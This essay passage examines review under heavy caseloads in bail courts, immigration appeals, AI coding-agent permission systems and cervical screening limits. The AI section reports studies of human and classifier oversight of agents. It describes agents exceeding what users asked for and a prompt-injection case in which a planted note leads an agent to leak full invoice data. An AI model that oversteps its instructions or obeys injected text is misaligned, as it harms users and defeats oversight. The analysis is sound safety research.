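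A clearer change was that judges explained their decisions more often. Before the Act, they gave no reason in 49% to 88% of decisions, depending on the county. Afterwards they almost always gave one, and always did in detention cases. In Cook County, their reasons were also more likely to address facts the lawyers had raised.

New Jersey's reform offers some evidence that such hearings can lead judges to refuse detention. In January 2017, the first month of the new system, judges ordered detention in 283 cases and refused it in 223, or 44% of requests. In Harris County, judges had changed fewer than 1% of bail amounts. The two rates measure different things, and the New Jersey figures include felonies. But New Jersey prosecutors had to request detention and defend the request, whereas in Harris County detention was automatic if a defendant could not pay. Neither set of figures measures whether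 judges detained the right people.

### Written reasons and the problem of volume

Smith proposes that courts give written reasons whenever they do not release a person on recognizance. Courts would have to apply the legal factors to the facts of the case and give their reasons immediately or within a short deadline, such as 48 hours after arrest. If the court missed the deadline, the person would go free. Smith expects writing to make judges notice factors they might skip in a quick oral ruling, and to give a reviewing court something to check.

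Smith deliberately requires no written reasons for release on recognizance, which would make release the easy option for a busy judge. If time pressure favours the default outcome, as the earlier evidence suggests, this could reduce needless detention even if judges give each case no more thought. However, a hurried judge might release someone dangerous to avoid writing an explanation. Smith argues that closer attention would also help judges spot real danger, but the exemption gives them a reason not to look for it.

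The district court in *ODonnell* had ordered a version of this reform. On appeal, in *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), the Fifth Circuit left the findings of constitutional violations in place but removed the requirement for written reasons. The opinion, by Judge Edith Clement, declined to make the county "produce 50,000 written opinions per year" and said stating specific reasons in each case would be enough.

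That number is probably too high. About 40% of the county's misdemeanor arrestees in 2015, or some 20,500 people, stayed in jail until their cases ended. Writing a ten-minute statement for each of them would take about 3,400 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time officers. Even 50,000 statements would take only about five officers. The lawsuit named five hearing officers, so adding two or five would be a large increase in staff, but not an impossible one.

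Judges in Cullman County, Alabama, used a form with a box for each of 14 factors. A lower court objected that a tick beside "reputation, character, and health" didn't show whether the factor had helped or hurt the defendant. In *Schultz v. Alabama* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit considered the form adequate because most factors were simply present or absent, and it thought requiring oral findings would complicate the process unnecessarily.

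Smith accepts that writing out the reasons for each detention takes time but blames the burden on the number of prosecutions. Courts collect fees from many defendants and bear little of the cost of jailing them, so they have little reason to want fewer cases. If explaining every detention would overwhelm a court, Smith argues, the court should detain fewer people and prosecutors should bring fewer charges. That would mean changing the whole system, which offers little to someone in jail while the backlog grows. Automatic release at the deadline would protect that person, but only where legislators agreed to it.

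Harris County's bail hearings show how delay can become the main effect of a review. After the appeal, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas required an individual hearing within 48 hours of arrest. A June 2018 memorandum in *ODonnell v. Harris County, Texas et al* describes how this worked for seven categories of offence in which the county presumed that people should go free. Those who could pay bail left at once, while those who couldn't waited up to two days for a hearing that routinely released them.

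Judges may also comply with a writing rule without giving real reasons. Under a 2011 law in Kentucky, judges who departed from a presumption of release had to explain why in writing, and some just wrote "flight risk" or "danger." Hearing officers in Harris County sometimes wrote "Criminal History" or "Safety" on their forms. Judges may also ignore such a rule. According to a study Smith cites, federal judges made the specific findings required by law in certain securities cases only about 13.5% of the time.

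To discourage stock phrases, Smith suggests that the reviewing judge consider only the official's written reasons and, if they are too thin, overturn the decision and release the defendant. But this works only if the reviewing judge reads the reasons critically, and Harris County's judges had been willing to approve almost every bail amount on the schedule.

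## Immigration courts: quotas, speed and appeals dismissed by default

US immigration courts decide whether people the government wants to deport may stay in the country. They have far more cases than they can hear promptly. Since 1999 the Justice Department, which runs the courts, has repeatedly changed their procedures to get cases decided faster. Some of these changes gave reviewers less time, while others altered what happens if nobody reviews a case.

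### From the charge to a federal court

A deportation case normally begins when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) charges someone with being in the country unlawfully. An immigration judge then holds a hearing, where the person can contest the charge or ask for protection such as asylum, for people who face persecution at home. The government does not pay for a lawyer, and only 33% of people in these proceedings had one in 2024. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which usually works from the written record. If the Board rules against the person, they have 30 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the decision.

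Of these reviewers, only the federal appeals judges are independent of the executive branch. Immigration judges and Board members work in the Justice Department under the Attorney General, who appoints them and can overrule them.

A deportation order becomes final only when the Board affirms it or the time for an appeal runs out, so someone whose appeal is pending generally stays in the country, though sometimes in detention. After the Board dismisses an appeal, petitioning a federal court doesn't automatically stop the deportation. Delays at the Board therefore help people appealing deportation, whether or not they have a good case, while quick dismissals help DHS.

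### Affirming without an opinion

The Board received fewer than 3,000 appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. In 1999 the department reduced the use of three-member panels and allowed a single member to affirm a judge's decision without giving reasons. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft required members to do this if they thought the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues were too settled or too minor to need an opinion. He also cut the Board from 23 members to 11.

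Affirming a decision now took less work than reversing it, much as granting a patent takes less work than refusing one. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the share of appeals the Board granted fell from about one in four to about one in ten. In *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions in Federal Court?* (2005), Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin estimated that the share of people who continued to a federal court after losing rose from about 5% to about 25%. This caused the surge in cases that made two appeals courts less willing to overturn rulings in unrelated civil cases.

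Federal judges found many errors in the Board's work, so spending less time on weak appeals may not fully explain why it granted fewer of them. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court had overturned the Board, wholly or partly, in 40% of the 136 cases it decided on the merits in one year. It had ruled against the government in 18% of 82 comparable civil cases. These figures come from one court and from people who thought their case worth pursuing, so they don't give the Board's overall error rate. But they suggest that single members were letting through many mistakes that a more careful reader could find.

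The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which manages the courts and the Board within the Justice Department, credits the 1999 changes with a 50% rise in the Board's productivity by 2001 (*Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals*, 2026). The office's statistics exaggerated how quickly people got a decision. In 2012 the department's inspector general found that the office reported an average of 54 days for appeals decided by one member, when the whole process took 372 days.

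### Guilty pleas in groups

Operation Streamline, which began in Del Rio, Texas, in December 2005, sped up criminal cases against people caught crossing the border. Most face a charge of illegal entry, a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of six months. They appear before federal magistrate judges, who belong to the judicial branch, and dozens of defendants may plead guilty and be sentenced in a single hearing. *Assembly-Line Justice* (Lydgate, 2010) reported that 99% pleaded guilty.

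A judge taking a guilty plea has to confirm that the defendant understands the charge and is pleading voluntarily. In Tucson, Arizona, judges questioned defendants as a group, and the defendants answered together. In *United States v. Roblero-Solis* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that this broke the rule requiring judges to address each defendant personally, because no judge could tell whether every one of about 50 people had said yes. The court let the convictions stand because the defendants had not shown that the error affected the outcome.

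Illegal entry is usually easy to prove, so a 99% plea rate doesn't show that the judges overlooked much. But a few defendants may have misunderstood the interpreter or may have a claim to US citizenship. Such defendants are rare, like the tools in the luggage experiments, and when defendants answer as a group, a judge can't easily notice the hesitation that might have identified them.

### A quota of 700 cases

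In March 2018 the Executive Office for Immigration Review told immigration judges that, from October, a satisfactory rating would require them to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of their appealed decisions sent back by the Board of Immigration Appeals. Over 250 working days, that is 2.8 cases a day. Some cases end in minutes because the person doesn't appear, but a contested asylum hearing can take several hours.

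The Justice Department said judges already completed an average of 678 cases a year, so the quota was only about 3% higher. But a minimum slightly above the average leaves many judges below it, especially those with complicated cases. The judges' union objected that the quota gave judges a personal interest in rushing cases, for example when someone asked for more time to find a lawyer.

The department suspended the quota in October 2021, under President Biden. By then the courts had more than a million pending cases, because new cases had arrived faster than judges could close old ones. The quota's effect on decision quality is hard to isolate, since the department was also hiring judges and changing asylum policy in those years.

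The 15% limit was meant to discourage careless decisions, but it works only if the Board reads the appeals. If the Board dismissed nearly all of them unread, a careless judge would have almost as low a rate of returned cases as a careful one.

### Dismissal as the default

On 6 February 2026 the Executive Office issued an interim rule that reversed the Board's default outcome to dismissal. A single member would dismiss each appeal "without further consideration" unless that member referred it to the full Board. A referred appeal would still be dismissed unless a majority of the permanent members voted within ten days of its filing to hear it. A federal court reviewing a dismissal would then review the immigration judge's reasons.

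The rule also cut the time to appeal from 30 days to 10, except in certain asylum cases. People would lose any argument they left out of their notice of appeal, even though many would have only heard the judge read the decision aloud and would have no transcript. Bond appeals and a few other types kept the old procedure.

The government based its case on the backlog, which had grown from 37,285 appeals in fiscal year 2015 to 202,946 at the end of fiscal year 2025. It also argued that hiring had not helped, since the Board completed 8,405 cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 with 28 members, but 11,473 in the last quarter with 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones. The department had meanwhile reduced the Board's authorised size to 15. It also reported that the Board had sustained 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits in about two years, or 0.2%. If nearly every appeal fails,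 a wait of several years mostly delays the same result, and a quick dismissal would let people reach a federal court sooner.

The quarterly figures show that a smaller Board can issue more decisions, but they don't measure whether those decisions were right. The 0.2% figure apparently leaves out remands, which are cases the Board sends back to the immigration judge. Fourteen former Board members called the department's statistics "misleading, or perhaps entirely false," according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

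Appeal success rates can depend heavily on how remands are counted. The Board has sustained 23 and dismissed 22 of the appeals filed since 2021 by Brooklyn Defender Services, a legal-aid group. It sent back 22 of the 23 sustained cases and issued a final decision in only one. The group won 51% of its decided appeals if remands count as wins, but 2% if they don't. Its clients had lawyers, and it may have chosen promising cases, so it probably did better than most. Some remands are also routine, for example to update a background check. Even so, a statistic that ignores remands is poor evidence that immigration judges rarely make mistakes.

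### The court's arithmetic

Brooklyn Defender Services and four other legal-aid groups sued to stop the rule. They argued that it denied people a meaningful appeal and made it nearly impossible to find and prepare a lawyer in time. They also said the department had acted unlawfully by adopting the rule without first inviting public comments.

In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined whether the Board could meet the rule's timetable and still consider appeals. The court relied on a brief by more than 60 former immigration judges and Board members. The ten-day window included at most eight business days, and often only five or six. In that time, a clerk had to register the appeal and check the fee, a staff lawyer had to review the record, a Board member had to decide whether to refer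 the case, and the full Board had to deliberate and vote. About 400 appeals arrived each day. The government's lawyer did not dispute this description of the steps. The court concluded that the overwhelming majority of appeals would get no meaningful consideration.

If 15 members shared 400 appeals a day, each would have about 27, or 18 minutes per appeal in an eight-hour day. Staff lawyers could do much of the reading, but the members could not divide the votes among themselves. If one appeal in ten went to a vote, each member would have 40 votes a day to consider. At 12 minutes per vote, that would fill the day, leaving no time for the more than 200,000 appeals already waiting.

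Under the new default, the Board would dismiss appeals it lacked time to review instead of delaying them as before, so it could meet every deadline without reading the appeals.

Judge Randolph Moss ruled on 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect. Federal agencies must normally invite public comment before adopting a rule, but the department claimed the exemption for purely procedural rules. Moss rejected the claim because most people would lose before their appeal had really begun. He noted that a rule dismissing every pending appeal would also make the Board more efficient, yet nobody would think it exempt from public comment.

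Moss struck down dismissal by default, the ten-day deadline and the rule that appellants lose any argument they leave out of the notice. He left several other changes in place, including a tighter schedule for written arguments. He did not decide whether immigration law allows dismissal by default or whether the policy was reasonable.

### The rule returns

On 13 March the Executive Office confirmed that the deadline was still 30 days. *Feds To Challenge Nix Of Fast-Track Immigration Appeals Rule* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in May the government said it would appeal. The government also kept collecting comments, and on 17 November it published a final rule that restored dismissal by default and the ten-day deadline for decisions issued from 17 December 2026. The department received 1,615 comments and, according to the official abstract reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for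 the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), made only minor changes.

La Opinión's *El DOJ revive el plazo de 10 días para apelar deportaciones* (2026) reports that the department says the comment process corrected the fault the court had found. That may resolve Moss's objection, but not the questions he left open. Navarro's *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (2026) reports that the Board also ended an exception for late appeals in extraordinary circumstances, six days after the final rule came out.

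The backlog had become much worse by then. The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026) reports that the Board received 169,538 appeals in fiscal 2026 and had 325,774 pending at the end of the year. It had started with 202,946, so it must have completed about 46,700, little more than a quarter of the number it received. At the same output per member, a Board of 15 would need about 54 members to keep up with new appeals alone.

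The government is therefore right that the current Board cannot read every appeal carefully. But the department chose the Board's size, much as U.S. Bank chose how many investigators to employ, and then reduced review to match.

The rule may also move some work to the federal courts. The Executive Office predicted no significant increase in petitions, partly because people who would have won at the Board would not have gone to court. But if the Board now dismisses their appeals, they will have a reason to go. A lawyer for one of the legal-aid groups estimated that an appeal to the Board takes 25 to 35 hours of work, while a federal petition can take hundreds. The surge in federal cases after 2002 also makes the government's prediction doubtful, although higher costs might now deter some people.

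### Why asylum denials reached 94%

Immigration judges denied 94.1% of the asylum cases they decided in June 2026 and granted asylum in 5.5%. These figures come from *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a report by TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that analyses government records. The judges decided more than 14,000 asylum cases that month. At the end of the Biden administration, they decided slightly under 8,800 a month and granted asylum in 32% of cases.

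Volume alone cannot explain the change, though more decisions and more denials might suggest that judges were rushing. Over the fiscal year, 743 judges decided asylum cases, so June's total is roughly 19 per judge, or about one per working day. The average for judges working that month was probably higher, because some of the 743 had left or had not yet started. Judges also hear other kinds of cases. Even so, this pace is much slower than 45 bail hearings in two hours.

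The number of grants supports the same conclusion. At the earlier grant rate, 8,800 decisions would include about 2,800 grants. If judges had kept granting that many and denied every additional case, the grant rate would have fallen to about 20%. Instead, grants fell to 771, so either judges must have been denying many more cases of the kind they used to approve, or the cases had changed.

Many of the judges deciding cases had changed. TRAC counted 279 judges who resigned or were fired in fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about 38% of those employed just before that period. Under Biden, an average of 5% had left each year. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 43% had served before President Trump returned to office.

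Policy also changed in April 2025, when the Executive Office encouraged judges to reject legally insufficient asylum applications without a full hearing. Pena (2026) reports in *Immigration Judges Now Have Authority to Dismiss Asylum Claims Without Hearings* that the Board later gave judges another way to do so, but that report dates from October and can't help explain the June figures.

New appointments do not account for the whole shift. TRAC identified 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points and a median of 28. These judges may have applied stricter rules or feared losing their jobs after so many colleagues had left. Their cases may also have been weaker, as TRAC notes that nationality, detention and legal representation all affect outcomes.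 Grant rates had already been falling for more than two years before Trump returned to office, so his changes can't explain the entire decline.

TRAC's totals can't be used to separate these causes or to determine how many denials were wrong. Once the new rule applies, the Board's decisions will show little about such errors either, because the Board will dismiss most appeals without examining whether the judge was right.

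## Approving the actions of AI agents

When an AI agent asks for permission too often, many programmers tell it which actions it may take on their computers without asking. The government responded similarly when the Board of Immigration Appeals had more appeals than it could read, by changing what would happen to the unread ones.

### From a prompt to a standing permission

A coding agent reads files, takes an action such as changing a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose its next action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it. The rest of the task waits until the user responds, which gives a user who wants the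 work done a reason to approve.

Users can avoid approval prompts by clicking "don't ask again," by writing a rule that always allows a type of command, or by running the agent in a mode that skips prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands.

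Some of these rules allow far more than they seem to. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files or send them to a stranger, since a Python program can do both. Anthropic therefore regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing every command. It reports that 43% of users had rules of this kind and 5% had rules that openly allow everything, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule.

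A single approval prompt can mislead the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The counts don't show how often either problem causes damage, because few people report a session in which nothing went wrong.

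Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%, and by August the company was reporting 97%. Approval was this high even though standing permissions remove many routine prompts, which might be expected to make users reject more of the rest. Agents may have improved, or users may have become less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign of growing acquiescence rather than better agents, and suggests checking with seeded tests.

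### One dangerous command in each session

In the seeded test that Anthropic published in August 2026, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions against what the user asked for and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only the tester or only the classifier stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

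| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, which would make people a weaker backup for the software. However, the testers saw these commands among many ordinary requests, and someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

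Judging either check also requires knowing how often it rejects harmless requests, which Anthropic didn't publish for this experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it probably wasn't blocking indiscriminately in August. Users in ordinary work reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers treated ordinary prompts the same way, they rejected dangerous commands about four or five times as often as ordinary ones, which makes their review somewhat selective but still close to a rubber stamp.

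### Did the testers get tired?

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests alert fatigue, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose when the dangerous command appeared. Anthropic says only that the command came "partway through each session," not whether its position was random.

This matters because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups consisted of different people. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, for example, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more of them by then. The late group would then contain a larger share of careless testers even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

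The classifier's block rate stayed flat across session lengths, which suggests that the later commands were not much harder to recognise. This makes fatigue a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out a difference between the testers.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small share of the misses. Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and 95 late in it, so at least 83 of those 95 misses can't be due to the length of the session. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts long before the study, since researchers have found that people become habituated to computer warnings. Others may not have understood the command or expected a dangerous one. A break after every 20 prompts might bring detection back to 17%, but not much higher.

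### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same people can therefore disagree with the agent quite often when they review a plan rather than a single action.

A plan comes once per task, while permission prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day. A plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, such as which feature to change and how. Users may have clear opinions about those choices without knowing what a long shell command does.

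But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a detection rate for dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that people mostly watch for problems with an agent's direction or approach. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings.

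Approving a plan doesn't make the later steps safe either, because an agent can depart from it. In the same survey, 51% of respondents had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats plan previews and single-step confirmations as separate safeguards, and reserves confirmations for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Nobody seems to have planted the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others to compare how often each group notices it.

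### How far to trust the company's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that users can safely let it run for longer. It says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). A week after publishing the experiment, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The testers might also have been more careful with their own projects, although from 13.6% they would have to improve a lot to match the classifier.

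Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a working company's database.

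This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the grading model may have made mistakes and users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed it well.

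The classifier also did worse on real cases than on harmful actions that Anthropic generated for testing. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Many of the 52 actions were in the set only because an employee had rejected them at the time, so some people do catch such actions. Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression."

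Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that independent researchers have also found that when the user's request is ambiguous, automated permission systems miss some actions that go too far. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

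Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on, even though people in the experiment blocked very little. The advice makes sense if people read more carefully when prompts are few and the stakes are obvious, but the experiment did not test that.

### Experiments in which people caught more

In two other experiments, reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, so 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan ran one of them to test whether people are safer if they set their own rules in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, had reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offers little transparency or control.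 Rules written by the user might avoid both problems.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had not approved automatically, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. Removing the eight harmless prompts didn't seem to make people more discerning, though 18 actions are too few to tire anyone.

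People in a third group wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules decided very little in advance, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 that went ahead, they had explicitly approved 133. Yan can't say why this group approved more often.

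Going beyond the request is less serious than running a dangerous command. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably welcome the call. Bad cases were also common (seven of 18), and the prompts described each action in plain language.

The second experiment varied what the prompt showed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so a user who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the original instruction.

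Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
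| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the fullest prompts, people approved less than half as many harmful requests as with the short description, but took about twice as long. They also rejected slightly more harmless requests. The advantage of linked evidence over a plain log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw linked evidence or a plain log.

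These detection rates would almost certainly be lower in ordinary work, because half the requests were harmful and people miss far more targets when targets are rare. But the comparison between prompts shows that some approvals that look like inattention come from missing information. People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though such requests were common.

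### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys can show how users think they handle permission requests, though not how well they detect problems. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. About 48% of those surveyed reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

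About 77% of users surveyed said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Saving attention for dangerous requests would be a sensible way to handle a long queue if users could recognise those requests at a glance. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do so, even though the commands they reviewed were meant to be clearly dangerous. The users surveyed may also overstate how carefully they read.

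Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code doesn't replace checking actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

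Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Causation could run either way, since some developers may have learned of such problems by approving carelessly.

People who approve an agent's actions without reading them may still be supervising it. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking each step and started watching the overall direction of the work. Supervising this way can correct a misguided approach, but a person can't interrupt in time to stop a command that destroys something in a second.

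Another way to reduce prompts is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model from 205 people's choices about which data an agent could share, and it predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But participants often gave agents more access than was appropriate, and a model trained on these choices can repeat the same mistakes.

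### Thousands of agents at once

All of these studies assume that one person supervises one agent or a few. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had run at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and each review took 33 seconds, as with the linked evidence above, about 275 people would have to review requests without a pause.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that one reviewer can't serve as the final check on many agents, because the reviewer's fatigue builds up across all of them. It proposes that systems account for a reviewer's limits when deciding which actions to send to a person. However, its curve for how reviewers perform as their workload grows comes from a simulation, and the paper names a study of real reviewers as the next step.

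## Daily workload limits that professions already set

Some other professions have had workload limits or targets for decades. The best documented limit covers the people who look for signs of cervical cancer in Pap smears. In the United States, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

### How cervical screening got its limit

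A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, usually spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist examines it under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. Most slides that look normal get no second reading, so if a hurried cytotechnologist misses abnormal cells, the result is usually reported as negative.

In November 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills," laboratories that gave screeners a financial incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits that article with opening the way to federal regulation. One high-volume laboratory, Central Pathology in Tarzana, California, processed nearly 700,000 smears a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests*, it required full-time screeners to read 100 slides a day and paid them a dollar for each extra case. State inspectors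 re-examined 1,103 smears and judged 234 (21%) misread, compared with an industry average of about 5%. Speed may not have been the only cause, because officials also accused the laboratory of reporting results from blank slides, which it denied.

California barred laboratories from asking a screener to read more than 75 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported that many laboratories got around this limit by paying per slide, since the law let screeners volunteer to read more. The president of the state's cytotechnologist association estimated that about 150 screeners around Los Angeles had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

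Congress responded to such problems in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The law required the Department of Health and Human Services to set maximum workloads because, as Judge Kessler (1995) explained in *Consumer Federation of America v. DEPT. OF HEALTH*, excessive workloads were causing high error rates. The department published the 100-slide limit in 1992. The limit applies to each person's total for the day, which closes both of California's loopholes.

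Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that officials had chosen the figures for the slide limit "without any scientific backing." The limit equals the daily quota at Central Pathology, and the head of another large California laboratory had called 80 to 100 slides usual for full-time staff. It therefore allowed a pace that busy laboratories already kept, while outlawing the worst excesses, such as quotas of more than 200 slides.

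### From a maximum to a normal day

The rule, as quoted by Roberson (2012), sets 100 slides as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set each screener's personal limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. But Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had limits set at the maximum.

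The limit is also lower for shorter shifts, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50 slides. If inspectors find that a screener went over the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen all of that day's slides. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch the problem itself, partly because the forms made it hard to compare slides with hours. CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994 as threats to public health, though not necessarily over workload.

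Other countries set very different limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists 80 slides a day in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy. Over an eight-hour day, the British limit allows 15 minutes per slide, three times the American allowance. Differences in screeners' other duties may explain part of the gap.

New York has had a stricter limit than the federal one, normally 80 Pap slides a day, or 96 for a screener with special approval. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone. That would cut the minimum average time per slide from the normal 6 minutes to 4.8.

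### What happened when screeners sped up

Much of the research on the limit concerns imaging devices that select parts of each slide for the screener to check. With the ThinPrep system, the screener looks at 22 areas and can pass the slide as negative if all of them look normal. Otherwise the screener has to examine the whole slide.

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this system in 2003, it set a limit of 200 slides a day. The main trial had involved eight screeners. Its highest daily figure, 320 slides, was extrapolated from one screener's best hourly rate, and nobody had read that many in a day.

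Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested higher screening speeds in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*. Three screeners used the device for eight weeks and did no other work. They kept their usual pace for three weeks, then went as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to go about 15% faster still. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

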